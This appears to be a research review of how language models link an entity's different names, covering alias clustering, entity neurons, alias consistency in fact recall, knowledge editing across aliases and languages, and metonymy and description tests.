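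The three baselines in the clustering study don't measure this effect because they don't use the sentence. A baseline that measured it would keep the sentence and replace the name with "X". If "X" in sentences about the United States clustered nearly as well as "USA" and "America" do, the cluster would reflect the topic more than the names. Another test would be to put "USA", "America" and "Canada" into the same sentence and compare the model's representations of the three names.

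Still, context can't be the only factor. If it were, spelling would hardly matter, and F1 would not drop so far for names like "Taugrés". However, people may use different names in different settings, such as an older name in accounts of older events, so dissimilar names may also appear in dissimilar sentences.

### Newer models and the names of states

All five models are old, and the largest has only 13 billion parameters. Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral arranged the entities similarly, and more like one another than like GPT-2, which suggests that the pattern is not specific to one of them. But these three models have closely related designs and similar sizes, and the result may not extend to today's much larger models.

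The nearest thing to a replication on newer models takes a different approach. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons that respond to an entity. A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward step, which detects a pattern in a token's hidden state and adds a fixed vector in response. Their prompts, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", give almost nothing away apart from the name, which largely avoids the problem with context. For every neuron they computed

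score = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*),

where *z* is its response at the name's last token relative to its usual response. A neuron that responds strongly and steadily across prompts scores high, and the highest-scoring one becomes the candidate for that entity.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidate neurons for 200 well-known entities were in the first six of 28 layers, which is consistent with the early peak in the clustering study. For each entity, the same neuron ranked first across different names: most spellings of "Barack Obama", the FBI's initials and full name, and "Paris" in several languages. The FBI result is the most informative because its two names have an edit distance of 0.90, in the range where the clustering scores dropped.

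The neurons also affected what the model could recall. When Yona and colleagues multiplied the activity of the Obama neuron by −3, the model's recall of facts about him fell to 0.12 on a scale where 1 is normal, while its recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at almost 1. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. The researchers also replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the entity's neuron there. The first token of a correct answer then appeared among the model's top five predictions for 63% of the questions it could normally answer, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's neuron.

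Most other models gave much weaker results, though Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model trained to follow instructions, kept the same neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. Qwen3-8B was noisier. Outside the Qwen family, different forms of a name led to exactly the same neuron in 50% of attempts for Llama-3.1-8B, 40% for Mistral-7B, and 30% each for OLMo-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B. The models with low figures may still connect the names, because a model could spread an entity over many neurons, which this method would miss but a clustering test could detect. The tests covered only a few famous entities, and Yona and colleagues warn that using two prompts per entity can make the choice of neuron unstable.

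Two names can also share a neuron when they refer to different entities. In the full list for Qwen2.5-7B, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same neuron, and both passed the suppression test. Troy and Helen of Troy also share one. The names in each pair end in the same word, which may be what the neuron detects, but that can't be the whole explanation because Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons.

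Neither study reports a separate score for country names. Apart from the plot of Georgia, the closest case is Japan and the Empire of Japan, which share a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B. Whether they should is debatable, because the empire was an earlier form of the same state. The shared last word, "Japan", could again be the reason they do. The list also includes China, India and Spain, each under one name, but not the United States.

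## Facts that are found under one name and missed under another

A model may recall different facts for two names even when their hidden states cluster together. The simplest check is to ask it the same question several times, changing only the name. One entity can have many names to test. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), a knowledge base of 38.4 million facts extracted from a language model, links 128 labels to the United States. It merged such labels during the extraction, because otherwise the facts about one entity would have been scattered over many entries.

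### Questions built from Wikipedia redirects

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues took their alternative names from Wikipedia. A redirect is a page that forwards readers to an article with another title, as "NYT" does to "The New York Times". Wikipedia's editors often sort redirects into categories, such as initialisms, birth names or misspellings, so a redirect supplies both a name and a description of how it differs from the title. Some redirects aren't names for the same thing, since a book's title may lead to the article on its author. The researchers therefore picked 33 categories by hand and put them in three groups:

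- alternative names and abbreviations, such as "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder
- spelling variants, such as "Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy
- common errors, such as "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo

The facts came from Wikidata, a public database, and covered 16 relations, such as occupation. For each fact, the researchers asked the same question using the article's title and its redirects. They dropped redirects that matched the name of another entity, so that ambiguity wouldn't cause errors. The resulting dataset, RedirectQA, has 14,672 facts and 30,560 pairs of a name and a fact. Of these pairs, 15,888 use a redirect, and in more than half of those the redirect is an alternative name or abbreviation.

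The 13 models ranged from Pythia-410M to OLMo 2 32B and included GPT-4o-mini, so none is close to today's best. Each prompt gave 15 sample questions and answers about other relations before the test question. An answer counted as correct if it contained any accepted name for the right answer. Nishida and colleagues called a pair of names consistent if the model answered correctly with both names or incorrectly with both.

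### Which names fail

Models were most consistent with spelling variants and least consistent with alternative names and abbreviations, and common errors usually fell in between. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard. Models did better with long versions of a name, possibly because these keep some of the words in the title. Larger models in a family tended to be more consistent, but no model was fully consistent. A second wording of the questions produced much the same pattern.

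These answers from Pythia-12B show the main cases:

| Question | With the article's title | With the redirect |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | David Guetta: DJ (right) | Jack Back: actor (wrong) |
| Sport | José García Castro: baseball (wrong) | Pepillo II: soccer (right) |
| Birthplace | J. M. Coetzee: Cape Town (right) | J M Coetzee: Cape Town (right) |
| Occupation | Stan Coveleski: baseball player (right) | Stan Covaleski: actor (wrong) |

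In the second row, the model answers correctly when given the alias but not when given the official title. Nishida and colleagues conclude that the title Wikipedia's editors prefer need not be the name that most easily retrieves a fact from a model. That is plausible for an athlete, whose nickname may appear in more match reports than his full name. But "soccer" is also a good guess for anyone called Pepillo, so the model may be guessing from the name, just as it seems to guess "actor" by default for people it doesn't recognize.

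In an earlier trial, the researchers added redirects to PopQA, an existing set of questions about entities of varying popularity. Pythia-12B's results for 14,489 pairs were:

| | Right with title | Wrong with title |
|---|---|---|
| Right with redirect | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong with redirect | 2,821 | 6,775 |

Pythia-12B answered correctly under one name but not the other in 23.7% of pairs. The model is less reliable than this figure suggests, because nearly half of all pairs count as consistent only because both answers were wrong. When the model answered correctly with the title, it failed with the redirect 40% of the time. When it failed with the title, it answered correctly with the redirect 8% of the time, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

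*Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) seems to conflict with this. It analyzed fact questions in four languages and found that different ways of naming the subject had no significant effect on the answers. However, its example compares "Tolstoi, Lev Nikolaevich" with "Lev Nikolaevich Tolstoi", which are the same words in a different order. If most of the variation was of this kind, it was closer to a spelling variant than to an alias, and we would also expect a small effect based on the RedirectQA results.

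### Name frequency and entity frequency

A model might do worse with an alias simply because it saw the alias less often in training. Nishida and colleagues tested this on the ten models whose training text is public. With software that links mentions to entities, they counted how often each entity appeared in that text under any name and how often it appeared under the exact name in the question. They analyzed only names that the software found at least once, which left about 4,300 combinations of a name and a fact.

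Both frequencies correlate with accuracy, but they also correlate with each other, since the most common names tend to belong to the most discussed entities. A partial correlation separates them. It removes from two variables whatever a straight-line fit to a third variable can predict, then correlates what is left. For variables *x* and *y* and a control *z*,

r(*x*, *y* | *z*) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

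With article titles, Pythia-12B's accuracy has a correlation of 0.244 with the logarithm of entity frequency and 0.197 with that of name frequency. The published results imply that the two frequencies have a correlation of about 0.83 with each other. The partial correlation for entity frequency, controlling for name frequency, is then

(0.244 − 0.83 × 0.197) / √((1 − 0.83²)(1 − 0.197²)) ≈ 0.15

The same calculation for name frequency, controlling for entity frequency, gives about −0.01, so the frequency of an entity's title adds almost nothing after accounting for how often a text mentions the entity by any name.

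Entity frequency kept a positive partial correlation with accuracy in all ten models, for both titles and redirects. The correlation stayed positive when the researchers kept only redirects that occurred more than ten times. This suggests that models share knowledge across an entity's names. Suppose two names each occur 1,000 times in the training text. The first is its entity's only name, while the second belongs to an entity with another 100,000 mentions under other names. If a model learned about each name separately, those extra mentions would not help with the second name.

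But the sharing is incomplete. For redirects, the frequency of the name itself also had a positive partial correlation in every model, though it was not always statistically significant. Sharing did not clearly increase in the larger OLMo 2 models. In the 32B model, the partial correlation for redirects was 0.114 with name frequency and 0.065 with entity frequency.

The effects are also small, as a partial correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Some of the correlation may come from counting errors. If the software often misses a particular name, the entity's total may reflect that name's true frequency better than the name's own count does. Mentions of one name may also improve accuracy under another because the two appear in the same documents. An article may introduce "Barack Obama" and then state facts about "Obama", and a model could learn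 to connect those facts with both names without merging the two.

### Asking whether two names match

Nishida and colleagues also asked Pythia-12B whether two names referred to the same entity, with questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" For each true pair, they made two false ones, one by changing a random character in a name and the other by substituting a similar entity. The model accepted only 33% of the true pairs and rejected 71% of the false ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two figures, was 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

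This test is weak evidence of how the model handles names internally. Pythia-12B had no training in following instructions, and it seems to have favored answering "no". Some of the false pairs are also questionable, because changing one character of a misspelled name usually produces another misspelling of the same name. The model accepted only 31% of true spelling variants, though its answers to factual questions were most consistent for that group. It can evidently find the same fact under two names without being able to state that they match.

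### Changing a fact under one name

Knowledge editing provides a more causal test. Researchers edit a model so that it gives a new answer to a question about an entity, then ask the same question using another name for that entity. If that answer changes too, the two names probably depend on some of the same parts of the model.

A common method is ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in the 2022 study that traced facts to the last token of a name. It changes one feed-forward step, in which a table of weights *W* converts one list of numbers, the key, into another, the value. The key *k* depends on the name at that token. ROME first finds a value *v*\* that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes *W* so that *k* produces *v*\*, while disturbing the values for other keys as little as possible. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks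 of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, write the change as

Δ*W* = *r* *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*), where *r* = *v*\* − *W**k*

Here *C* summarizes the keys that occur in a large collection of text. For a second name with key *k*₂, the edit changes the value by

Δ*W* *k*₂ = α*r*, where α = *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₂ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

The second name receives the whole change if α is 1 and none of it if α is 0. Verma and colleagues use this formula to compare languages, but the same algebra applies to two names in English. A ROME edit made with "Prince" therefore affects "Prince Roger Nelson" only to the extent that the two names produce similar keys at the edited layer.

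*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) presents RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether editing one fact in a model also changes the other facts that it should. One example gives the musician Prince a fictitious sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, then tests whether the model names the same sibling for Prince Roger Nelson, the musician's full name. Alias tests like this were among the easiest. Accuracy on them was at least 86.8% for every combination of model, editing method and dataset, while accuracy on the logical consequences of an edit was sometimes as low as 5.5%.

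The alias scores are high partly because Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and only test questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. These criteria would usually have excluded an alias that the model had never connected with the fact.

More recent scores are much lower. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, tested 120 edits from the part of RippleEdits about well-known entities. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the edited question and to the same question with an alias.

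| Method | GPT-2 XL, edited question | GPT-2 XL, alias | Llama-2-7B, edited question | Llama-2-7B, alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 25 | 48 | 24 |
| ROME | 96 | 53 | 99 | 73 |
| MEMIT | 55 | 22 | 98 | 79 |
| IKE | 96 | 1 | 93 | 5 |
| SAKE | 45 | 70 | 47 | 63 |
| MEGA | 80 | 64 | 82 | 64 |

The first three methods change the model's weights, and MEMIT is a version of ROME that spreads the change over several layers. IKE adds the new fact and some examples to the prompt. SAKE and MEGA (Cao and colleagues' own method) alter hidden states while the model runs, but only when a detector classifies the prompt as being about the edited fact. Their alias scores therefore depend partly on whether the detector flags prompts that use the alias.

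With MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, the alias score for well-known entities was 100% in the 2023 study and 22% here. Failed edits explain part of the gap, since MEMIT changed the answer to the original question only 55% of the time. They can't explain ROME's result on Llama-2-7B, where almost every edit worked but about a quarter of the alias questions still failed. Cao and colleagues also describe no filter for aliases that the model already handled, and the lack of one is the other likely reason for the gap.

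*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 311,000 edits across 25 subject areas, and some of its tests use aliases. One edit teaches a model that geotechnical engineering is a branch of construction engineering, and the test asks about "geotechnics". The text of the edit includes the phrase "also known as geotechnics", which makes the test easier than it looks. The alias scores appear only in a chart, but most editing methods did worse when a question combined an alias with other difficulties, such as an extra step of reasoning. Across all the tests of whether an edit spreads to related questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51% when edited with ROME and 52% when unedited.

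### Edits in one language, questions in another

Names in different languages are a harder case. In *Breaking Boundaries*, Banerjee, Halder and colleagues (2024) edited two multilingual models in English, then asked about the edited facts in German, Spanish, Italian and French. On CounterFact, a standard set of false facts for editing tests, the models gave the new answer 35% to 57% of the time, compared with 65% to 87% when the edit was in the language of the question.

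The tests in Hindi, Tamil and Kannada used a separate model specialized in each language. Edits made in English changed at most 1% of the answers in Tamil and Kannada. But these models were hard to edit anyway, and even edits made in Kannada succeeded at most 21% of the time. The Hindi results varied widely between editing methods, with 56% for ROME and 2% for MEMIT.

Some edits may carry over between languages because the name doesn't change. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that edits made with a method called LangEdit can spread between languages. In one example, a model is taught in English that Carl Sagan worked at the BBC, then asked in Spanish where he worked. "Carl Sagan" is the same in both languages, so this example tests a change in the language of the question, not a change of name.

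Chinese and English names rarely match in this way. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, wrote 1,010 edits about topics such as Chinese history and literature and matched them with English versions. They applied 1,000 of them to Llama-3-8B with MEMIT and measured how much of the new answers the model produced:

| Language of the edits | Chinese questions | English questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63% | 20% |
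| English | 44% | 75% |
| Both | 63% | 73% |

MEMIT's 44% score in Chinese after English edits probably isn't evidence of transfer. Another method, PMET, scored 42% to 43% in Chinese and about 20% in English, whichever language the edits used. PMET apparently changed very little, so these are probably close to the unedited model's scores. An unedited model can score well above zero because the measure compares answers token by token, and a wrong answer may share tokens with the right one. If PMET's scores are close to those of the unedited model, MEMIT's edits hardly transferred between the languages in either direction. Hu and colleagues could also give the same fact different new answers in Chinese and English, and the model then answered differently in each language.

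The changes from Chinese and English edits pointed in nearly perpendicular directions inside the model, and editing in both languages produced almost exactly the sum of the two changes. The researchers conclude that the model stores knowledge for the two languages separately.

Verma and colleagues examined where such edits fail. With AlphaEdit, a refinement of MEMIT, English edits to Llama-3.1-8B on CounterFact succeeded 97% of the time in English, 90% in German and 54% to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. An edit counted as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one after the edit. This standard is lenient, since a model that lacks a fact in Urdu may already give the new answer a higher probability beforehand. The keys differed more sharply between languages, with α reaching about 0.4 for German, near layer 12, but staying below 0.08 at every layer for Hindi and Urdu in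 the same model.

Similar keys would not be enough, however. Let *r*₁ be the change that the English edit makes and *r*₂ the change that the other language needs. One can split *r*₂ into γ*r*₁, which lies along the English change, and *r*⊥, which is at right angles to it. The size of the remaining error is

‖error‖² / ‖*r*₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖*r*⊥‖² / ‖*r*₁‖²

The first term measures whether the edit applies the right amount of the English change. The second measures how much of the needed change lies in directions that the English edit doesn't affect, and this was the main obstacle. When Verma and colleagues trained the model to make its keys more alike across languages, α rose substantially, but the edits transferred only somewhat better.

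### Separate stores or weak access

If a model answers a question correctly for "Prince" but incorrectly for "Prince Roger Nelson", it may have learned facts about each name separately and never learned this fact for the longer name. Or it may have a single set of facts about the musician that the longer name activates only weakly.

The frequency results are evidence against fully separate storage for each name, since mentions under one name seem to help with another. The alias scores from 2023 are too. If an alias that already worked had its own copy of the fact, an edit made with the main name should have left the alias's old answer in place, but the new answer nearly always appeared. Scores dropped in later tests, which apparently included aliases that had never worked, and we would also expect that drop if the problem were weak access.

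Cohen and colleagues found that after MEMIT edits to well-known entities in GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer for every alias, but kept the right answer to only 24% of questions about other facts that should have stayed the same. An edit this imprecise might make the model give the new answer for anything that resembles "Prince", whether or not the names share a store.

IKE scored 1% and 5% on aliases, even though the new fact was in the prompt and the model only had to connect the two names. A model can therefore miss a fact under an alias even when there is only one copy to find and storage is not the problem. The examples in IKE's prompt may have taught the model to apply new facts too narrowly, since GPT-3 got every alias question right in 2023 with a simpler prompt that began "Imagine that".

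Cases like Pepillo II fit either explanation, because the model could store separate facts under the alias or retrieve shared facts more reliably through it. For names within one language, the evidence favors the view that names share some of their facts and that the model retrieves those facts more reliably under some names than others. How much is shared may differ between pairs of names.

Across languages, the editing results point more toward separate stores, but the evidence is weaker than Hu and colleagues suggest. An English edit pushes the model toward an English answer, while a Chinese question needs a Chinese one, so the two changes could be perpendicular even if both languages used the same stored fact until they produced the answer. Verma and colleagues also caution that the layer an editor changes may not be where the model stores the fact. A better test of names would keep the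 question and answer in English and replace only "the United States" with "美国".

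## Capitals that stand for governments, and descriptions that replace names

Metonymy changes which names a model should connect from one sentence to the next. In "The White House denied the report", the name of a building stands for the president's staff, and in "The Kremlin denied the report", the name of a fortress in Moscow stands for the Russian leadership. In "Australia beat Canada", the names of two countries usually stand for their teams.

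### When names should stay apart

Names that stand for a government are often not interchangeable. "Washington" in a diplomatic report usually means the US government, while "the White House" leaves out Congress. "Washington passed a budget" is therefore an ordinary sentence, but "the White House passed a budget" would describe a constitutional crisis. A rough guide to which representations should be close is whether one expression can replace the other without changing what the sentence reports:

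| Sentence | Name | Should come close to | Should stay apart from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington recalled its ambassador. | Washington | the US government | the city |
| The museum moved to Washington. | Washington | the city | the US government |
| The White House criticized Congress. | the White House | the president and staff | the whole US government |
| Australia beat Canada at soccer. | Australia | the Australian team | the Australian government |

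Full convergence would be an error in all of these cases. If "Washington" and "the US government" always produced the same hidden state, a model could not associate the city with a mayor and the government with a president. "The United States" can replace "Washington" in a sentence about a treaty, but the model should still distinguish the two because a country has properties, such as a coastline, that its government lacks.

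When a place name stands for a government, its representation should still include the place. *SemEval-2007 Task 08* (Markert and Nissim, 2007) quotes a sentence in which people "arrived in Nigeria, hitherto a leading critic of" something. The single mention of Nigeria refers to both the place where they arrived and the government that had been a critic. A hidden state can hold both meanings. In a diplomatic report, a good representation of "Washington" would resemble that of "the US government" in the directions the model uses to work out who acted, and would represent the city in other directions.

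### Tests with place names

Most tests require a program only to decide whether a name is literal or metonymic. Markert and Nissim ran a competition in which programs did this for country names in excerpts of up to four sentences from the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. The metonymic names stood mostly for people, such as a government or a team, and occasionally for an event, as in "Sex, drugs, and Vietnam have haunted Bill Clinton's campaign". Of the 908 test examples, 721 were literal, so a program that always answered "literal" would have been right 79% of the time. Two of the five competing programs did worse.

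In *Minimalist Location Metonymy Resolution*, Gritta, Pilehvar and colleagues (2017) introduced ReLocaR, a set of about 2,000 Wikipedia sentences that name countries and capitals. About half of the names are metonymic. Their program used a grammar parser to find the word that the name depends on, often a verb, and took up to five words from there as input, leaving out the name itself.

Li, Vasardani and colleagues (2020), in *Target Word Masking for Location Metonymy Resolution*, replaced the name with "X" and trained BERT to classify the name from the rest of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

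| | SemEval-2007 | ReLocaR |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "literal" | 79 | about 49 |
| Best system of 2007 | 85 | – |
| Gritta and colleagues | 83 | 84 |
| BERT, name visible | 85 | 91 |
| BERT, name masked | 88 | 94 |
| BERT, name masked, trained on the other dataset | 75 | 75 |

Masking helped because the training sets are small. If "Vancouver" occurs once in training, as a metonym, a program may learn to treat it as metonymic everywhere. Memorizing names can also raise a program's score on a larger dataset, WiMCor, which has 206,000 sentences but only 1,029 different names. BERT scored over 99.5% when the test names also occurred in training, and about 94% when they didn't.

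These scores reveal little about how a model represents the entity. A program can work out from "X rejected the treaty" that X is probably a government, but not which one, so it can recognize that a name is metonymic without identifying what it stands for. The training also adapted BERT to this one task, so the results don't show what a language model represents when it reads a text without such training.

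### Disagreement over the right answer

The low scores in the last row of the table come partly from the datasets' different labeling rules. Markert and Nissim count "Britain's current account deficit" as literal, while Gritta and colleagues count "Sweden's budget deficit may rise next year" as metonymic. A program that learned one rule perfectly would mislabel such cases in the other dataset.

Li and colleagues seem to overstate this difference. They write that "Moscow opposed the sanctions" would be literal under the 2007 rules, but those rules treat a place name as metonymic when it stands for a government that acts, as in "America did once try to ban alcohol". *KIND* (2021), an Italian dataset of named entities, marks a place name as an organization whenever the place acts, as in "Germany withdrew from negotiations", and doesn't use the word "literal" in its labels.

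Some cases are hard to label even under a single rule. Li and colleagues reviewed 150 of their program's errors and disagreed with some of the official answers. One sentence describes a player in "the England national under-17 football team". The official answer is that "England" is metonymic, presumably because a team is involved. Li and colleagues consider it literal, and the word "team" already refers to the team, so "England" can refer to the country. Another sentence mentions "aid from Malaysia to Kosovo". The official answer is again "metonymic", but the aid came from a place as well as a government, and the sentence fits either reading.

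Such cases limit how high a meaningful score can be. Gritta and colleagues disagreed with up to 11% of the labels in the 2007 test set, and Zhang and Gelernter disagreed with about 8% in *Exploring Metaphorical Senses and Word Representations for Identifying Metonyms* (2015). A program that shared their judgments would score 89% to 92%, and BERT with masking already scores 88%. On ReLocaR, the annotators agreed on 91% to 93% of the sentences before discussing them and on 97% to 99% afterward. BERT scores 94%, which is above the range before discussion, so it probably learned some of the annotators' habits along with the distinction. At this level, a gain of a few points is weak evidence that a model understands metonymy better.

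### Claims that chatbots miss metonymy

Some critics have cited mistakes with metonymy as evidence that chatbots don't understand language. *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023) describes a test sentence in which a waiter says that "the loud omelet" wants another beer. The chatbot missed that this meant a noisy customer and replied that the wording might contain an error, since omelets don't usually drink beer. Saba (2024), in *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed*, gives similar examples with names. In one, a model took "Australia" in a sentence about beating Canada to mean the country, rather than its soccer team. In another, it did not distinguish the city of Barcelona from its soccer club and its citizens.

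These are single examples, without a count of successes and failures. Saba suggests testing a model by asking it to list the entities and relations in a text. A model that lists "Australia" as the winner may only be repeating the name in the text, as is normal in newspaper results.

Results are more favorable in larger tests. *ConMeC* (Ghosh and Jiang, 2025) contains 6,000 Wikipedia sentences, and the task is to decide whether a common noun in each is metonymic, as in "The desk called the school police". In the paper's method, the model first picks a category for the noun, such as container or location, and then reasons through instructions written for that category.

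| | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Always answering "not metonymic" | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, simple question | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, two steps, majority of several runs | 79 |
| GPT-4o, two steps | 83 |
| BERT, trained on these data | 87 |

The wording of the question seems to matter a lot. With the two-step method, Llama and GPT-4o did about as well as BERT on containers, producers, products and locations. They did much worse when an object stood for its owner or for something it causes. For example, both missed a sentence in which a man "first heard the Native American flute". Here "flute" means the music.

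Ghosh and Jiang also tried the two-step method with Llama on the place-name data. Its F1 for metonymic names, which combines how many it found with how often its reports were correct, was 86 on ReLocaR and 50 on SemEval-2007. BERT scored 90 and 61 after training on each dataset. Both did worse on SemEval-2007, where metonyms are rarer. Llama had no training examples showing what the 2007 rules count as literal, so some of its errors there may come from applying different rules.

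The highest scores come from *MetFuse* (Ghosh and Jiang, 2026), which rewrote 1,000 literal sentences so that a place or institution replaced a person. For example, "The Queen officially pronounced Turing pardoned" became "Buckingham Palace officially pronounced Turing pardoned". The models then classified the noun as metonymic or not. Gemini-2.5-Flash had an F1 of 94, Llama-3.1-70B 90, Qwen3-30B 85 and GPT-OSS-20B 67. GPT-OSS-20B was nearly always right when it labelled a noun metonymic, but it found only 52% of the metonyms.

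However, a model could often answer this test from the noun alone, because the literal sentences are about people and the metonymic ones are mostly about places and institutions. Adding literal sentences with the same nouns as the metonymic ones, such as "Buckingham Palace needs a new roof", would remove this shortcut.

The blanket claim that chatbots miss metonymy is therefore wrong, and these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, which are well behind today's best. But they all used direct questions about metonymy, while Saba complained about what a model assumes when nobody mentions it. A closer test would be to give the model "Australia beat Canada 2–0" and ask how many players the winner had on the field.

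### The missing experiment on hidden states

No published study appears to have compared a pretrained language model's hidden states for literal and metonymic uses of place names. The closest work covers other words, other figures of speech or other kinds of model. *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (2024) trained probes on BERT to distinguish senses of words such as "newspaper", which can mean a company or a copy of the paper. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) studied 28 common nouns with related senses, but left out two proper nouns because their similarity measurements were unstable. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) probed metaphor, and *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined image models.

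In the MetFuse study's one comparison of hidden states, Ghosh and Jiang measured the cosine similarity between the noun in each literal sentence and its metonymic replacement, such as "laboratory" for "researchers". The average was 0.71 in GPT-OSS-20B, 0.91 in Qwen3-30B and 0.58 in Llama-3.1-70B. There is no matching figure for a literal "laboratory", so we can't tell from these numbers whether metonymy brought the two nouns closer together.

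Similarity rose by 0.01 to 0.02 in these three models when the sentence also had a metaphorical verb, as in "The laboratory sculpted a rational statement". Ghosh and Jiang conclude that the verb makes the metonymy more explicit. But these models read only from left to right, so a verb after "laboratory" can't change the noun's state. The increase must come from other differences between the sentences, such as rewording before the noun. In BERT, which reads in both directions, the increase was only 0.002.

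A better design already exists for common nouns. Ghosh and Jiang describe earlier work by Pedinotti and Lenci, who compared "glass" with "wine" in "the man sips the glass" and in a literal sentence such as "the man grabbed the glass". An experiment on capitals could follow the same plan:

1. Write pairs of passages that end in "Washington", one about the government and one about the city. The words that reveal the meaning must come before the name.
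2. Collect average states for unambiguous expressions such as "the US government", "the Russian government" and "the city of Washington" from other passages.
3. At each layer, measure how much closer "Washington" is to the US government in the political passage than in the one about the city.
4. Subtract the same figure for the Russian government.

For the states *w*_gov and *w*_city at "Washington", and the average states *u* and *r* for the US and Russian governments, the result is

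shift = [cos(*w*_gov, *u*) − cos(*w*_city, *u*)] − [cos(*w*_gov, *r*) − cos(*w*_city, *r*)]

The subtraction matters because a passage about diplomacy may bring every name in it closer to every government. Suppose the name's similarity to the US government rises from 0.60 to 0.72, and its similarity to the Russian government rises from 0.55 to 0.64. The shift is 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.03, so three quarters of the rise toward the US government came from the topic. Putting "Moscow" in the same passages should reverse the sign. Spelling can't explain the result, because both representations are of the same name.

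Activation patching could then test whether the model uses the difference. A researcher would copy each state at "Washington" into the position of "X" in "The leader of X is the". The model should favor "president" if the state represents the government and "mayor" if it represents the city. If both states led to "president", the model might have merged the city with the government, or it might just associate "Washington" with presidents. Patching in the state for "the city of Washington" would help distinguish these explanations. If neither state had any effect, the model might still work out the meaning at a later word, so later words would be worth checking before concluding that it never does.

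If the shift is real, the experiment could also measure whether "Washington" in the political passage is closer to the government of the United States than to "the United States" as a territory. This would test whether the model wrongly merges the government with the country.

### Entities that the text never names

A description can refer to an entity without using any of its names, as "the country between Canada and Mexico" does. Here too, a model can connect expressions too closely. Saba points out that Paris is the most populous city in France but might not always be. Similarly, someone who told her friends about Madrid may not have told them about "the capital of Spain", since she might not know that Madrid is the capital. A model should therefore be able to use information about Paris when it processes "the most populous city in France", while still distinguishing the description from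 the name.

To answer some questions, a model has to identify an entity that appears in neither the question nor the answer. A 2025 study by Anthropic, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers approximated the model's feed-forward steps with a network of more interpretable features, then followed how one feature affected another:

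1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which the prompt never mentions.
2. Features for "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals.
3. These and the Texas features together promote "Austin".

To test the middle step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended on an internal representation of the state. The model also had a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so it could partly rely on having seen the two cities together. The example shows that a description can activate features for an entity much as its name would, but not how reliably other descriptions do so.

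*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) suggests why models can fail when a description replaces a name. The study used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which require the model to identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. Models identified the unstated entity in early layers but carried out the second step only in later layers, which may lack the necessary fact.

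The researchers tested this by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gives the model another chance to look up the fact. This corrected up to 66% of the models' wrong answers. That figure counts a question as fixed if any of the attempted pairs of layers worked, so it is an upper limit and not the success rate of a ready-to-use method. Still, the result is consistent with Nishida and colleagues' finding that a model can have a fact but fail to retrieve it under a particular alias. With a description, the model also has to identify the entity before it can look up anything about it.

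### From a description to a name

*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested whether a description alone produces a hidden state similar to the one the name produces. The study used 200 everyday objects and three small models. Each prompt described an object without naming it and ended with "This object is called". The study compared the hidden state at "called" with the state at the end of the object's name in a separate sentence.

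The right name competed with ten others of similar length and familiarity. It scored 1 if it was the most similar, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third and so on, so guessing would average 0.27. The table also includes the logit lens, scored in the same way, and a patching test, which copied the state at "called" into a prompt with no real description. The patching rows show how many times more probable the right name became than when the copied state came from the description of a similar object. These factors are calculated from the average change in log probability.

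| | Qwen2-0.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, halfway through the layers | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Similarity, three quarters through | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Logit lens, three quarters through | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Patching, halfway through | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Patching, three quarters through | 2.0 | 2.2 | 72 |

Halfway through, the state was slightly more similar to the right name than to the others, but copying it did not help the model name that particular object. Three quarters of the way through, copying it clearly helped. Two results make it less likely that the similarity reflects only the word the model is about to write. The logit lens was much worse at picking out the name, especially in SmolLM2-1.7B, and removing the directions most closely tied to the name's spelling from the state barely changed the similarity score.

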